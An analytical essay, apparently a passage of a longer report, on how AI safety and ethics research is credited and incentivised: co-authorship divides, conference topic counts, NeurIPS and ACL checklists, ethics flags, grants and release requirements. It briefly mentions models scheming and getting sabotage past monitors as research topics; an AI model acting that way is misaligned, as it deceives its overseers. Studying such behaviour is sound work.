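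### Why 83.1% is probably too high

The labels come from the same papers as the links, which inflates the result. Two people whose only papers are two they wrote together will always get the same score, whatever they think of the other community. By the study's definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written together, because a joint paper would give both the same keywords. Every link across the divide must therefore involve at least one mixed author, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned to the community closer to that author's score.

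They tested whether their result could be due to chance by shuffling the labels among authors and by rewiring the links at random. Neither test can detect this problem, because both break the connection between an author's label and the papers that produced it. A better method would be to label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they wrote separately.

The study also includes a network of papers, which mostly avoids the problem. It links two papers if they share an author, and each paper's label comes from its own text. Homophily was 71.2%, against roughly 52% for random links. Of the links involving a safety paper, only 46.5% led to another safety paper. The divide therefore looks real, but many people evidently publish on both sides.

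Even a complete separation wouldn't prove that either community penalises the other, because people write papers with their supervisors, their office neighbours and others who know the same methods. Evidence of a penalty would have to come from rejections, grants or job offers, which the study's homophily figures don't include. It would be more informative to compare the later careers of researchers who start publishing in both areas with those of similar colleagues who stay in one.

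### Two arguments between the communities

Roytburg and Miller suggest that two disagreements explain the separation, though they don't test this. They call one the distraction argument. Its proponents say that talent, money and attention are limited, and that catastrophes from advanced AI are improbable or far away. They conclude that spending heavily on preventing such catastrophes takes resources from people whom AI already harms, such as job applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool, and postpones justice for them until someone has dealt with a speculative danger.

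A defender of safety research could deny that the danger is improbable. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction, calling that risk a distraction just assumes they are wrong. The distraction argument also works only if safety and ethics draw on the same resources, which is doubtful for money. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, American federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field rely on donors who fear catastrophe. If these donors stopped funding safety, I doubt many would fund fairness research instead.

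The distraction argument is stronger for attention and staff, where one community can lose when the other gains, even if they respect each other's work. An engineer at an AI company who spends the year on a bioweapons classifier can't spend the same year finding out why the model gives worse advice to people who write in dialect. Lawmakers also have limited time.

Safety researchers are more likely to make the scoping argument that ethics researchers often recommend things nobody knows how to build. An engineer can work out what to change in a training run from a request to block instructions for making nerve gas, but not from a request to "make the system just".

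This complaint is fair to make about some ethics papers, but many ethics proposals are specific, such as testing a model's error rate separately for each group of users. Others aren't addressed to engineers. If a welfare office shouldn't use a prediction system to cut off payments, the remedy is a rule for the office, which no change to the model can replace. Safety researchers have also worked with vague goals. "Make sure the system does what we intend" is no easier to code than "make it fair", and they made progress by finding narrower problems within it.

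The two communities may therefore credit the same feature differently. A filter for racist abuse can seem trivial to someone worried about extinction, while a monitor that watches AI agents for sabotage can seem far-fetched to someone studying benefit fraud algorithms. Some features, such as a method for explaining a model's decisions, should appeal to both, since it could help a rejected loan applicant to appeal and a safety team to spot deception. Roytburg and Miller identify this overlap as a promising area for joint work.

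### How the safety community gives standing

In most sciences, young researchers earn standing by publishing papers reviewed by strangers, but the AI safety community has built other routes. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined four of the community's main activities: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argued that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, someone might read a forum, get careers advice from its writers, and later do research that the forum discusses.

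The main forum is LessWrong, which began as a site about human reasoning. The AI Alignment Forum is its more selective offshoot. Its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to become a member, and that applicants must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by first posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. A professor with fifty conference papers could therefore have less standing there than a student who has written several admired posts.

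Fellowships are another route. Applications to MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, have grown roughly twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that the program is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Fellows receive training, and employers can see that somebody they know has already vetted them.

The community has few donors, and many of them are connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI.

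Personal trust matters throughout. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently recruited a team, told Transformer that choosing someone he already knew was much easier because he had to vet strangers from scratch. This is a sensible way for a small team to save time, but it also means that a capable engineer in Nairobi who has built an excellent filter may get less credit for it than a mediocre engineer who lives near a safety organisation's office in Berkeley.

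### Distance from universities

The best argument for doing research outside universities is that academic publishing is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that this is like three years elsewhere. A study of how a model behaves may be out of date by the time reviewers approve it. Reviewing is also unpaid, and some overworked academics use ChatGPT to do it, so a forum post may well get better criticism than a conference submission.

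The explanation is also partly historical. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Researchers who couldn't get credit for their work at universities had good reason to set up somewhere they could. Krueger also asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were all too busy and nobody wanted to.

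"Everyone I want to talk to already works with me" also sums up the case against such a closed group, because people who mostly read each other's work can mistake agreement for evidence. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with studies of ape language from fifty years ago. Those studies went wrong partly because researchers saw what they hoped to see. The paper argues for stricter evidence because it treats scheming as a serious risk. Language researchers have the more mundane complaint that newcomers from the safety community keep reinventing methods already in the literature.

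Distance also makes it harder to convince outsiders that safety features are worthwhile. A regulator deciding whether to require a certain kind of monitor will ask who has checked that it works, and approval on a community's own forum is weak evidence. Transformer's criticisms are more credible because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the publication had little to gain from making them.

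The separation may be shrinking. *You should go to ML conferences* counted about a third of the best-paper awards at one ICML as relevant to safety or alignment, and guessed that conferences offer two to three times as much near-term safety work as the community's own channels. This is one person's guess, based on a broad definition of relevance. Still, most conference safety papers have no known link to the community's organisations or funders, so a researcher who reads only the forums will miss a lot of safety work.

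### Which topics reach the conferences

The 2026 conference count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, assigned each of its 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 topics.

| Topic | What it studies | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How models work inside | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to fool a model | 298 | 12.8% |
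| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find weaknesses | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Filters and similar protections | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people can't easily check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether models could help cause serious harm | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | Watching models for bad behaviour | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks when AI systems interact | 45 | 1.9% |
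| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | Theory of goal-directed systems | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | Laws, rules and institutions | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | Limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | What may happen, and how to prepare | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | Models made to misbehave so people can study them | 5 | 0.2% |
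| Biorisk | Biological dangers | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems can be harmed | 2 | 0.1% |

Safeguards, monitoring and control, the topics closest to explicit safety features, account for 261 papers, or 11% of the total. Some alignment training, such as training models to refuse, also belongs with them. Even so, researchers at these conferences write much more about understanding and attacking models than about adding protections to them.

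The boundaries between topics are rough because each paper gets only one. A paper on a monitor that reads a model's internal activity could count as monitoring or as interpretability. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

### Four explanations for the imbalance

**Some topics suit conference papers better.** A student can study the internals of a small open-weight model on modest hardware and produce an experiment with clear results. Strategy and policy work is much harder to fit into that format, and it accounts for only 61 papers even when combined with agent foundations. The many papers on attacks also fit this explanation, since a successful attack is easy to demonstrate.

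But filters also suit conference papers, because their builders can count the attacks the filters block. Control research produces numbers too, such as how often a model gets sabotage past a monitor. Suitability for experiments therefore doesn't explain why there are more than three times as many papers on interpretability as on safeguards, or why there are only nine on control. Control probably has so few partly because researchers only began to treat it as a subject of its own around the end of 2023.

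**Funders and leading figures may have favoured interpretability.** Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the detailed computations inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributed that enthusiasm to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, made a similar point more cheerfully in 2024, writing that "there is free pizza", that students need advisers and that funders need grant recipients.

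Direct funding can't account for most of the 657 interpretability papers. Researchers thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 safety papers, which would be only 18% of the 657 even if all of them were about interpretability. Funders could still have had an indirect effect by paying for the fellowships and early papers that made the subject fashionable. The data behind the count are public, so someone could compare the topics of papers with and without a link to the community. If interpretability were just as common among the unlinked papers, the funding explanation would look much weaker.

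The community's preferences don't match the table very well either. Participants interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, testing models from the outside, and governance research. Interpretability has the most conference papers, but governance has only 26. Researchers' enthusiasm for a topic seems to lead to conference papers only when the work suits conferences.

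**Companies may reward topics they can use.** Alignment training helps make a chatbot saleable, and red-teaming finds embarrassing failures before customers do. Interpretability is less useful commercially because few customers pay to know how a model works inside. The publication Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work.

Companies could also reduce the number of papers on useful topics by keeping their results private. A detailed description of a filter helps competitors and people trying to get round it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications, and that this shaped which projects people were willing to start. Someone might therefore be promoted for building a safeguard that never appears in a count of conference papers. This would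 affect only part of the table, though, since researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on at most a tenth of the safety papers.

**Researchers may publish some topics elsewhere.** The count leaves out preprints and blog posts, which is the most convincing explanation for why it includes very few control papers. Redwood Research, a non-profit that did much to establish the subject, already reaches many people who might use its ideas through its own blog, so it needs conference papers less than a doctoral student looking for a job does.

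But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if interpretability researchers published nothing elsewhere, control researchers would need to have published 648 of their 657 papers elsewhere to match them. The forums also contain a lot of interpretability work, so control must be a much smaller subject, even if the count of nine papers understates its size.

I suspect interpretability leads mainly because it gives students interesting experiments they can afford, and partly because it is fashionable. I also suspect control is nearly absent because it is new and its researchers publish elsewhere. Without the rejected papers, we can't tell from this evidence whether reviewers dislike safety features.

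### Ambitious work, jobs and grants

Researchers also argue about which kinds of safety work the community rewards. In a 2026 post on *Dan Braun's Shortform*, the safety researcher Dan Braun wrote that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". He wanted to thank people who had received neither riches nor much praise for taking risks on ambitious ideas that hadn't worked out.

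Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed about jobs, because many are at AI companies that push people towards whatever problems matter now. He disagreed about funding. He also doubted that ambition deserved encouragement in general, and said that LessWrong readers were too credulous about new and ambitious research directions. He thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field, because talented people could have been doing something else and because its apparent ambition had made the research worse.

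Braun then said he had mixed up people who give up money and reputation to do work they think is valuable, whether or not it is ambitious, with people trying to solve fundamental problems. He gave the example of Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might resemble the brain. Byrnes has funding, but Braun expected Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much by doing less ambitious safety research at a lab.

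The only substantial figure in the discussion came from a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, who could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the past year for mathematical research aimed at stronger guarantees of safety, by people trying to reduce the risk of misaligned AI. This was more than Coefficient had spent on its two main calls for technical proposals in 2023 and 2024, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that funders refuse to fund ambitious work. But the grantmaker admitted that the figure didn't settle the question. We don't know how many good ambitious proposals were turned down, or how much more easily a modest proposal would have been funded.

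Other commenters thought the problem was a shortage of people who could judge proposals. Ambitious proposals often have no early milestones, and one commenter guessed only a few dozen people could evaluate them properly. If so, a funder with unlimited money and no prejudice would still tend to choose projects that are easier to check. Braun later said he wasn't accusing grantmakers of an easily fixable mistake, and that he would say the same about almost any field.

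If Braun is right about jobs, many people who build safety features should benefit. A better filter, or a refusal method that blocks fewer harmless questions, is usually modest, useful soon and easy to test, and he thinks employers favour those qualities. People working on protections for systems that don't exist yet would be at a disadvantage, because they can't show an employer that anything has improved.

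### Working with the labs or against them

Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, makes a different complaint about status. He distinguishes the "inside game", which means influencing AI companies by winning their trust and looking for compromises, from the "outside game", which means putting pressure on them through publicity and politics. Douglas thinks a sensible movement would do both, but that local incentives lead people to favour the inside game too much.

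As examples, he says that Coefficient Giving once made one of its largest grants to get a seat on OpenAI's board, that it has never directly funded campaigns for a pause, and that its former chief executive has gone to Anthropic. He adds that Constellation, a shared workplace that houses respected safety groups, has offices for many lab employees, and he understands that it withdrew the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's access because that group was too far outside. He has also heard of people applying for safety fellowships mainly as a quick way into a lab, and he thinks junior researchers hold back from criticising the companies.

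Douglas presents these observations, several of them second-hand, as guesses and impressions. Some are probably easy to confirm, such as where a funder's money went. It would be harder to show that junior researchers keep quiet to protect their careers, since many may agree with the labs. But Braun shares part of the worry. He proposed a day for all lab employees to say publicly what they expect from superintelligence, because he thinks most stay silent for fear of their employers or of standing out among colleagues.

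I haven't found a direct reply to Douglas, but other writers have taken conflicting positions. *The invisible side of AI governance* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the community neglects quiet work inside governments and international bodies because open letters and press statements are easier to see. Both could be right, since a community might admire insiders at labs and overlook insiders at ministries. *Let's have more partial insiders* argues that outsiders can work closely with labs and still criticise them, and that people overestimate how much access they would lose by criticising openly. If that's true, some junior researchers are censoring themselves to avoid a penalty they would rarely face.

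Another possible answer to Douglas is that insiders have earned their standing. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* describes jobs at frontier labs as prestigious, extremely well paid and among the best for gaining research skills. Insiders may also know things that others don't. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* tries to estimate this advantage for safety research, model capabilities and technical advances, and notes that a two-month lead would be worth more if progress sped up. Such a lead is a good reason to listen to insiders about what models can do, but it doesn't make them better judges of whether their employer should be building those models.

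The outside game has prestigious supporters too. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues against the idea that well-meaning companies should race ahead to gain time for safety work. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the position that people who think their lab is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave and tell governments and the media why. Buterin was arguing with Scott Alexander, one of the writers the community most admires. Their dispute is about what people should do, but it suggests that someone who leaves a lab in protest will find influential admirers as well as critics. Some Anthropic employees had welcomed Coxon's public warnings after he resigned.

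Money may strengthen the pull that Douglas describes. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many lab employees to become very rich when their companies go public, and to spend some of the money on AI policy, where only a handful of organisations are ready to receive it. Donors who made their fortunes at Anthropic might be reluctant to fund campaigns to shut it down, but employees who think their company is moving too fast may be the ones who would fund outside pressure.

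The inside game appeals to people who build safety features because a filter or monitor for a frontier model protects nobody until the company running that model agrees to use it. If Douglas is right, the AI safety community rewards people for getting into a position to influence that decision. But it may be rewarding the position itself. Douglas has heard people complain in private that Anthropic's fellows mostly aren't doing safety work, and worry that saying so would antagonise the company. If a lab's name on a CV counts for more than what someone did there, someone who spent the year building a good monitor gets no more credit than a colleague who spent it making the model better at coding.

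## Attempts to change the incentives

Several groups have tried to make safety work more rewarding, or at least harder to skip. Conferences have told authors to write about possible harms, funders have offered money for safety research, and lawmakers and AI companies have proposed conditions that developers must meet before releasing a model. Researchers have studied the conferences' rules fairly closely but have hardly studied the other attempts.

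### The NeurIPS impact statement

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering its possible good and bad consequences for society. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and authors could say it didn't apply if their work was very theoretical. Reviewers could also flag a worrying paper for a team of ethics experts.

The rule resembled an earlier proposal by computer scientists who wanted peer review to make authors confront the harm their work could do. If it worked, an author who noticed a way to misuse a model might add a filter, restrict the release, or at least warn others who could study how to prevent the misuse.

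NeurIPS was unclear about whether a broader impact statement could hurt a paper's chances. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the conference's FAQ page ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of the statement, while its call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. The two rules are compatible, since a paper can be dangerous however well its authors describe the danger. But together they gave authors a reason to say little, because a frank account of the risks brought them no benefit and could give an ethics reviewer something to object to.

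### What authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and the shortest consisted only of "Not applicable". About 10% of papers had an opt-out like this, including 25% of theory papers but only 2% of applications papers.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, appeared in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which won one of the conference's best paper awards. Discussing misuse, bias and energy use at that length didn't stop the paper from winning, but it probably didn't help much either, because people admired the paper for what the model could do.

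Authors seemed more eager to discuss benefits than harms. Synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. This is a crude measure, as Ashurst and colleagues admit, because an author can describe a benefit or a harm without using those words.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. The most common type of impact was efficiency, mentioned in 30% of them, followed by bias (24%), robustness or reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 6% mentioned effects on employment. Efficiency is usually a merit, so some authors were praising their method in a section meant partly for harms. Others listed benefits and ended with a single sentence of warning.

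Both teams cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom spent less than two hours on their statement. Respondents tended to see the statement as a burden, though 16% asked someone else for help with it. Some supporters of the rule said thinking about the consequences was the most valuable part.

None of this shows whether the rule led anyone to build a safety feature. By the time authors write such a section, they have usually chosen the problem and finished most of the experiments, so adding a safety feature would mean redoing the work.

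### From statement to checklist

Many authors disliked the rule, and some complained about it on social media. The organisers found that authors wanted clearer guidance and more freedom over where to discuss these questions. Some authors seem to have confused the statement with the section of a grant application that asks how a project will benefit society. Theorists could fairly object that nobody knows what people will do with a new theorem, although three quarters of the theory papers included a statement. A more general objection is that authors are badly placed to judge their own work, because they know little about its social effects and have an interest in playing down the bad ones.

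In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist. The checklist included a question about whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society, along with questions on matters such as reproducibility. The new rule was easier to follow, but any discussion of those effects now counted towards the page limit. Authors got an extra page that they could use for anything, so a paragraph about misuse left less room for other material, such as another experiment.

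NeurIPS has kept the checklist. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes that year's version, which asked authors to answer "Yes", "No" or "NA" to each question and justify the answer. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a paper about email software, reproduces more recent instructions. NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without the checklist before review, but answering "No" is generally not a reason for rejection. Reviewers see the answers and should treat them as one factor in their evaluation. The conference publishes the answers with the final paper.

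For example, *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) answers "No" to the question about broader impacts, explaining that it briefly mentions a benefit and doesn't address any negative effects. This follows the rule, and it is hard to see much danger in a better statistical test. But a paper on a more dangerous subject could give the same answer just as easily.

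*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that a long checklist teaches researchers to think of ethics as bureaucracy. It suggests conferences could ask for ethics statements with the abstract, a week before the full paper is due. This might produce more thoughtful statements, but a week is too short to redesign an experiment.

### Compliance and credit

A rule can increase compliance without changing how much credit researchers get for safety work. A researcher who spends a month making a model safer gets no more from the NeurIPS checklist than one who writes "No" and a sentence of explanation. Since both avoid rejection, authors have a reason to do the minimum.

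In 2025, EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, published the Responsible NLP checklists for all its accepted papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined 3,214 of them in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* and report that 53% of authors in the main programme dismissed the potential risks of their work.

It is probably too harsh to say that the 53% dismissed the risk question. The researchers examined only 223 explanations for a "No" to that question, equal to about 12% of the main programme's 1,809 checklists, so most of the 53% seem to have answered "not applicable". That could be a sensible answer for a paper on grammar.

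Other findings are better evidence of carelessness. When authors answered "No" to any question, about 45% of their explanations were missing or had ten words or fewer. A short explanation can be adequate, such as "We used no data", but 17% of those who answered "No" about risks gave no explanation. The researchers also found contradictions in 281 checklists (15.5%), although their abstract gives the figure as 6%. For instance, an author might say that a paper used no datasets or similar materials, and then that it documented them.

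The closest thing to evidence that reviewers reward researchers for preventing harm is an earlier study, described by Jinnath and Zhao, of 10,405 submissions to language conferences. Papers with more "Yes" answers on a checklist had higher acceptance rates. But the result can't show that reviewers reward preventing harm, because the checklist was about reproducibility and careful researchers probably write better papers as well as ticking more boxes.

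### What happens after an ethics flag

An ethics flag puts more pressure on authors than a checklist does, because a specific concern about their own paper is harder to ignore. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted several papers conditionally on ethical grounds and rejected one outright. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such flags change the research at ICLR, where reviewers flagged 107 submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026.

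The researchers found 2,498 flagged submissions, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later versions of those papers, checked each match by hand, and found 446. They then compared the two versions of each paper to see what the authors had done about the concern. "Procedures" means things like consent and access to data, and "methods" means the data, models and experiments.

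| What changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 83% of cases, the authors made no change or changed only how they described the work. In the other 17%, they took steps such as adding safety tests, removing details that identified people, or changing how they released their data.

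The researchers also read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern behind a concession, and the next conference's reviewers might never hear of it. Three authors agreed to interviews, and one of them said review was closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

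The 17% could be too low as a measure of influence, because the sample leaves out authors who abandoned a project after a flag. It could also be too high, because authors often improve a paper between submissions, and without a comparison group of unflagged papers, nobody knows how many would have made the same changes without a flag.

The totals also suggest that a flag only slightly lowers a paper's chance of acceptance. ICLR accepted about 26% of the flagged papers, compared with 30% of all papers in Xu and colleagues' data for 2021 to 2026. Almost half of the flags came in 2026, when the conference accepted a smaller share of papers than usual, so the true gap is probably narrower. The flagged papers may also have differed in quality from the rest.

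Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check what happened. This would make it harder for authors to keep resubmitting until they get more lenient reviewers. A mistaken flag would also follow a paper from one conference to the next, so authors would need a way to contest it. Nishi and colleagues also propose an ethics review before the full paper, while authors can still change their plans. This early review is more likely to produce safety features, but it would create a lot of extra work for conferences that already struggle to find reviewers.

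### Documentation and downloads

Developers who share models on Hugging Face can describe each one in a model card, a page that explains how they trained it, how well it works and what its limitations are. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 of these cards. Developers filled in the section on training most often and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

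The team then ran an experiment, which is rare in this subject. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, added the cards to the models' pages, and tracked weekly downloads. They report that adding a card was "moderately correlated" with an increase in downloads.

That wording is suitably cautious, because downloads are erratic and 42 models is a small sample. If downloads of similar models typically rose or fell by about 50% over the same period for unrelated reasons, the average change across 42 models would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction, and a modest benefit would be hard to distinguish from chance. Automated programs also download models repeatedly, so a rise in downloads needn't mean that more people chose the model after reading its card.

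Whether a model card is a safety feature depends on what it contains. A warning not to use a model for medical diagnosis counts, because its stated purpose is to prevent harm and it is part of how the developer releases the model, but instructions for running the model don't. Most cards contain both, so the experiment can't show which part attracted users, though clear instructions are the more likely explanation. A better test would give some models a full card and others the same card without the warnings. If downloads didn't differ, developers would at least know that being open about a model's limitations doesn't drive users away.

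### Prizes, tracks and grants

Prizes and grants can reward good work directly, whereas checklists mostly penalise omissions. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ways to make a model report the information it has, even when a false answer would look better to the person checking. None of the 197 proposals it received solved the problem, but it awarded 32 prizes, none larger than $20,000. Including smaller awards for honourable mentions, it gave out $274,000.

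The contest shows that a small organisation can quickly get many people to think about a hard question, but not that the winners got better jobs or stayed in the field. Prizes also pay people after they do the work, which suits those who can afford to work for nothing.

Conference tracks change who judges a paper. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave AI alignment its own track in 2025, so reviewers should know the subject and compare safety papers with one another. Hiring committees may, however, come to see the track as an easier way to get a paper accepted. No published study seems to have compared the acceptance rates or later citations of the track's papers with those of similar papers in the main programme, so its effect on the credit researchers receive is unknown.

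Grants matter most to people who can't do safety work without a salary or computing power. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has run a £15 million programme for alignment research. A reader commenting on an article in Transformer claimed that the institute could fund only half of the projects it wanted to. The comment gives no source, so the figure is weak evidence. If it is roughly right, the programme was limited by money rather than by a lack of good proposals.

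High demand for grants wouldn't show that the grants change what people work on. Some applicants would have done the same research with other money, and some may have added the word "alignment" to an existing plan, which is how safetywashing can start. But when a funder has to turn down half of the projects it likes, researchers could compare the applicants who only just received money with those who only just missed out, counting how many in each group are still working on safety three years later. No such results are available yet.

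### A proposed code for safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes changing what counts as good safety research. Its eight principles include publishing plans in advance, reporting failures, inviting outsiders to attack the results, and keeping a list of what remains uncertain. A reviewer scores a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle. Exploratory work faces only light requirements, while a claim a company uses to justify releasing a model has to meet all eight.

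Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University checked ten alignment papers as a pilot. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its main claim. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, but if they were typical, independent checking probably occurs in less than 28% of the literature. Authors can admit a limitation in a paragraph, but an independent check takes another team's time, and neither team currently gets much credit for the check.

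The proposal includes random checks to prevent empty compliance. A dishonest author will fake compliance if the work saved outweighs the expected punishment, which is the chance of a check multiplied by the penalty for being caught. For example, if real compliance takes four weeks and the penalty is equivalent to losing forty weeks of work, conferences need to check more than 10% of papers. Checking that many would take a lot of work, but conferences could concentrate on the papers that companies and governments rely on most.

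The proposal also addresses the disadvantage of going first. A laboratory that accepts hostile checks on its own has to pay for them while its competitors don't. If a conference requires the checks from everyone, accepting them doesn't put any laboratory at a disadvantage. Funders could also set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets to pay for the checks, which would make finding flaws a paid job.

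Three objections seem likely:

- The code could make safety research less attractive. If a paper on a filter needs an outside attack team and a paper on faster training doesn't, a student with six months left will choose faster training, or describe the filter as work on "robustness" to avoid the rules. Conferences could reduce this problem by paying for the checks, or by applying the same standard to any strong claim.
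- It favours rich laboratories, which have the staff and computing power to document everything. The proposal recommends shared testing tools and subsidised computing, but somebody would have to fund them before the rules took effect.
- Nobody has shown that higher scores lead to safer systems. Navaie also scored eight well-known papers, and a second person who rescored three of them mostly agreed. This suggests that people can apply the scale consistently, but not that it measures anything useful. The proposal itself calls for a trial that compares researchers who follow the code with others who don't.

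Until someone runs that trial, the code's effect on credit and on safety is unknown.

### Making safety a condition of release

Managers in AI companies often judge staff by the products they launch, so an engineer whose filter causes a delay may get little credit. Outside requirements could reverse this even if nobody cared more about harm. If the law forbids a launch without a filter that usually takes four weeks to build, an engineer who can build it in three brings the launch forward by a week. The company then has a commercial reason to hire and promote that engineer and give them computing power.

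But a requirement gives companies a reason to reward whatever it measures. If a law requires a filter but doesn't specify how well it must work, a company will value the engineer who can produce a bad one in a week.

Illinois will require developers of the most capable models to undergo audits from 2028. A safety team could then tell managers that an outside auditor will ask for evidence, which is a stronger argument than an appeal to conscience. The prospect of a bad result gives managers a reason to fund the team if it could delay a release or embarrass the company in public, but may not if it would only lead to a private letter. It also matters who chooses the auditor, because an auditor who depends on the company for future business has a reason to be lenient.

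*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns that organisations can carry out risk management as an end in itself, without reducing any risk. Its example is Boeing, which added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem had worked well in a military plane, but the MAX-8 version differed in important ways that the company didn't explain to pilots. Fatal accidents followed. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it showed an auditor good results for a model in a chatbot, then released the same model as an agent that can use a computer.

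In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could examine models that only employees use and internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, neither of which is covered by a rule about public releases.

Embedded evaluators could also give engineers who think a monitor is too weak someone to tell besides a manager trying to meet a launch date. This works only if the evaluators can publish what they find and the company can't remove them for being difficult. They may grow friendly with the people they evaluate, especially if they hope to work at the company. Both pledges are voluntary, so the companies could withdraw them.

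A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on similar arguments, and OpenAI has proposed requiring safety cases for advanced AI. Developers would then have to show that a model is safe enough, whereas now critics usually have to show that it is dangerous. A company might argue, for example, that its model can't give a novice much help with making nerve gas because a classifier stops nearly all such requests and staff investigate the rest. Each part of that argument needs test results, so the company couldn't launch the model without the people who build and test the classifier.

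The company would still be writing the safety case for its own product, and would have an incentive to make it persuasive. A regulator would need enough expertise and access to find the weak points. Even a case written honestly can't cover everything, because people can use a general-purpose model in more ways than anyone can test. Critics will probably also accuse OpenAI of regulatory capture, since large companies can more easily afford long safety cases.

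Nobody has yet measured whether any of these three requirements changes promotions, budgets or the number of safety features that companies build. The Illinois duty offers the best opportunity to measure this, because its start date is known in advance. Companies could record how often they promote safety staff and how much computing power those staff receive before and after 2028, then compare the changes with those in other teams. They are unlikely to publish such figures voluntarily, so an auditor would probably have to ask for them.
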